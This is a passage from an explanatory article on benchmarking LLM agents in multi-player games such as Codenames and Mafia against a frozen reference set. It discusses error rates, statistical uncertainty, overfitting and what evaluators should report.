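The organizers also released MG-Ref, a set of reference opponents built from leading small-model entries, so that agents tested a year apart can face the same opponents and have comparable scores. A new agent plays 198 games against this set: 30 of Blotto, 36 each of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames, and 96 of Mafia. Only the new agent's rating changes, so drift in the opponents' ratings can't inflate it.

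In Codenames, the new agent plays each role nine times and is paired equally often with each of three reference agents. One of them, STARS, gave illegal clues in 17 of its 69 games. STARS was presumably the codemaster in only about half of those 69 games, so it gave illegal clues in roughly half of the games in which it was codemaster. A new agent will guess for STARS in six games and will probably lose about three of them because of STARS's illegal clues.

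The Mafia test has only four reference agents, so one appears twice in every game. The organizers recommend more than 15 active agents for stable ratings and describe the Mafia score as a local estimate. With 96 games, the margin of error is about 10 points overall, about 17 points for the roughly 32 games as a mafioso, and about 25 points for the roughly 16 games as the detective.

Frozen opponents also become outdated. These are all small models from 2025, and two much stronger agents might both beat them nearly every time. Because the set is public, developers can train against it. An evaluator can keep a second set of opponents private and replace it regularly. A large drop in score from the public set to the private one would suggest overfitting, provided that earlier agents scored about the same on both.

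### What to report

A reader should be able to tell from the published results whether a team coordinated well or won for some other reason. For that, the evaluator should report:

- The win rate in each role and the number of games behind it, along with the result of random play where someone can calculate it.
- How many games were clean and how many ended with an error by the agent, its partner or an opponent. The clean-game win rate belongs next to the overall one, not in its place. Dropping all games with errors would excuse an agent like STARS for its own illegal clues, and it may leave mostly the games against more careful opponents.
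- The model, version and prompt of every partner and opponent, how often each pair met, and whether the developers could have trained against them.
- At least one direct measure of coordination, since a rating doesn't contain one. In Codenames or Decrypto, this could be the gap between matched and mixed pairs or the rate of misunderstandings. In Mafia, it could be how often mafiosi vote together compared with pairs of villagers.
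- A 95 percent interval for every win rate and the σ of every rating, with a note on whether the ranking survives a different order of games or the loss of one partner.
- The complete game records and the rules for handling invalid actions. Without the published counts, nobody could have noticed that the "opponents" in the MindGames audit included partners.
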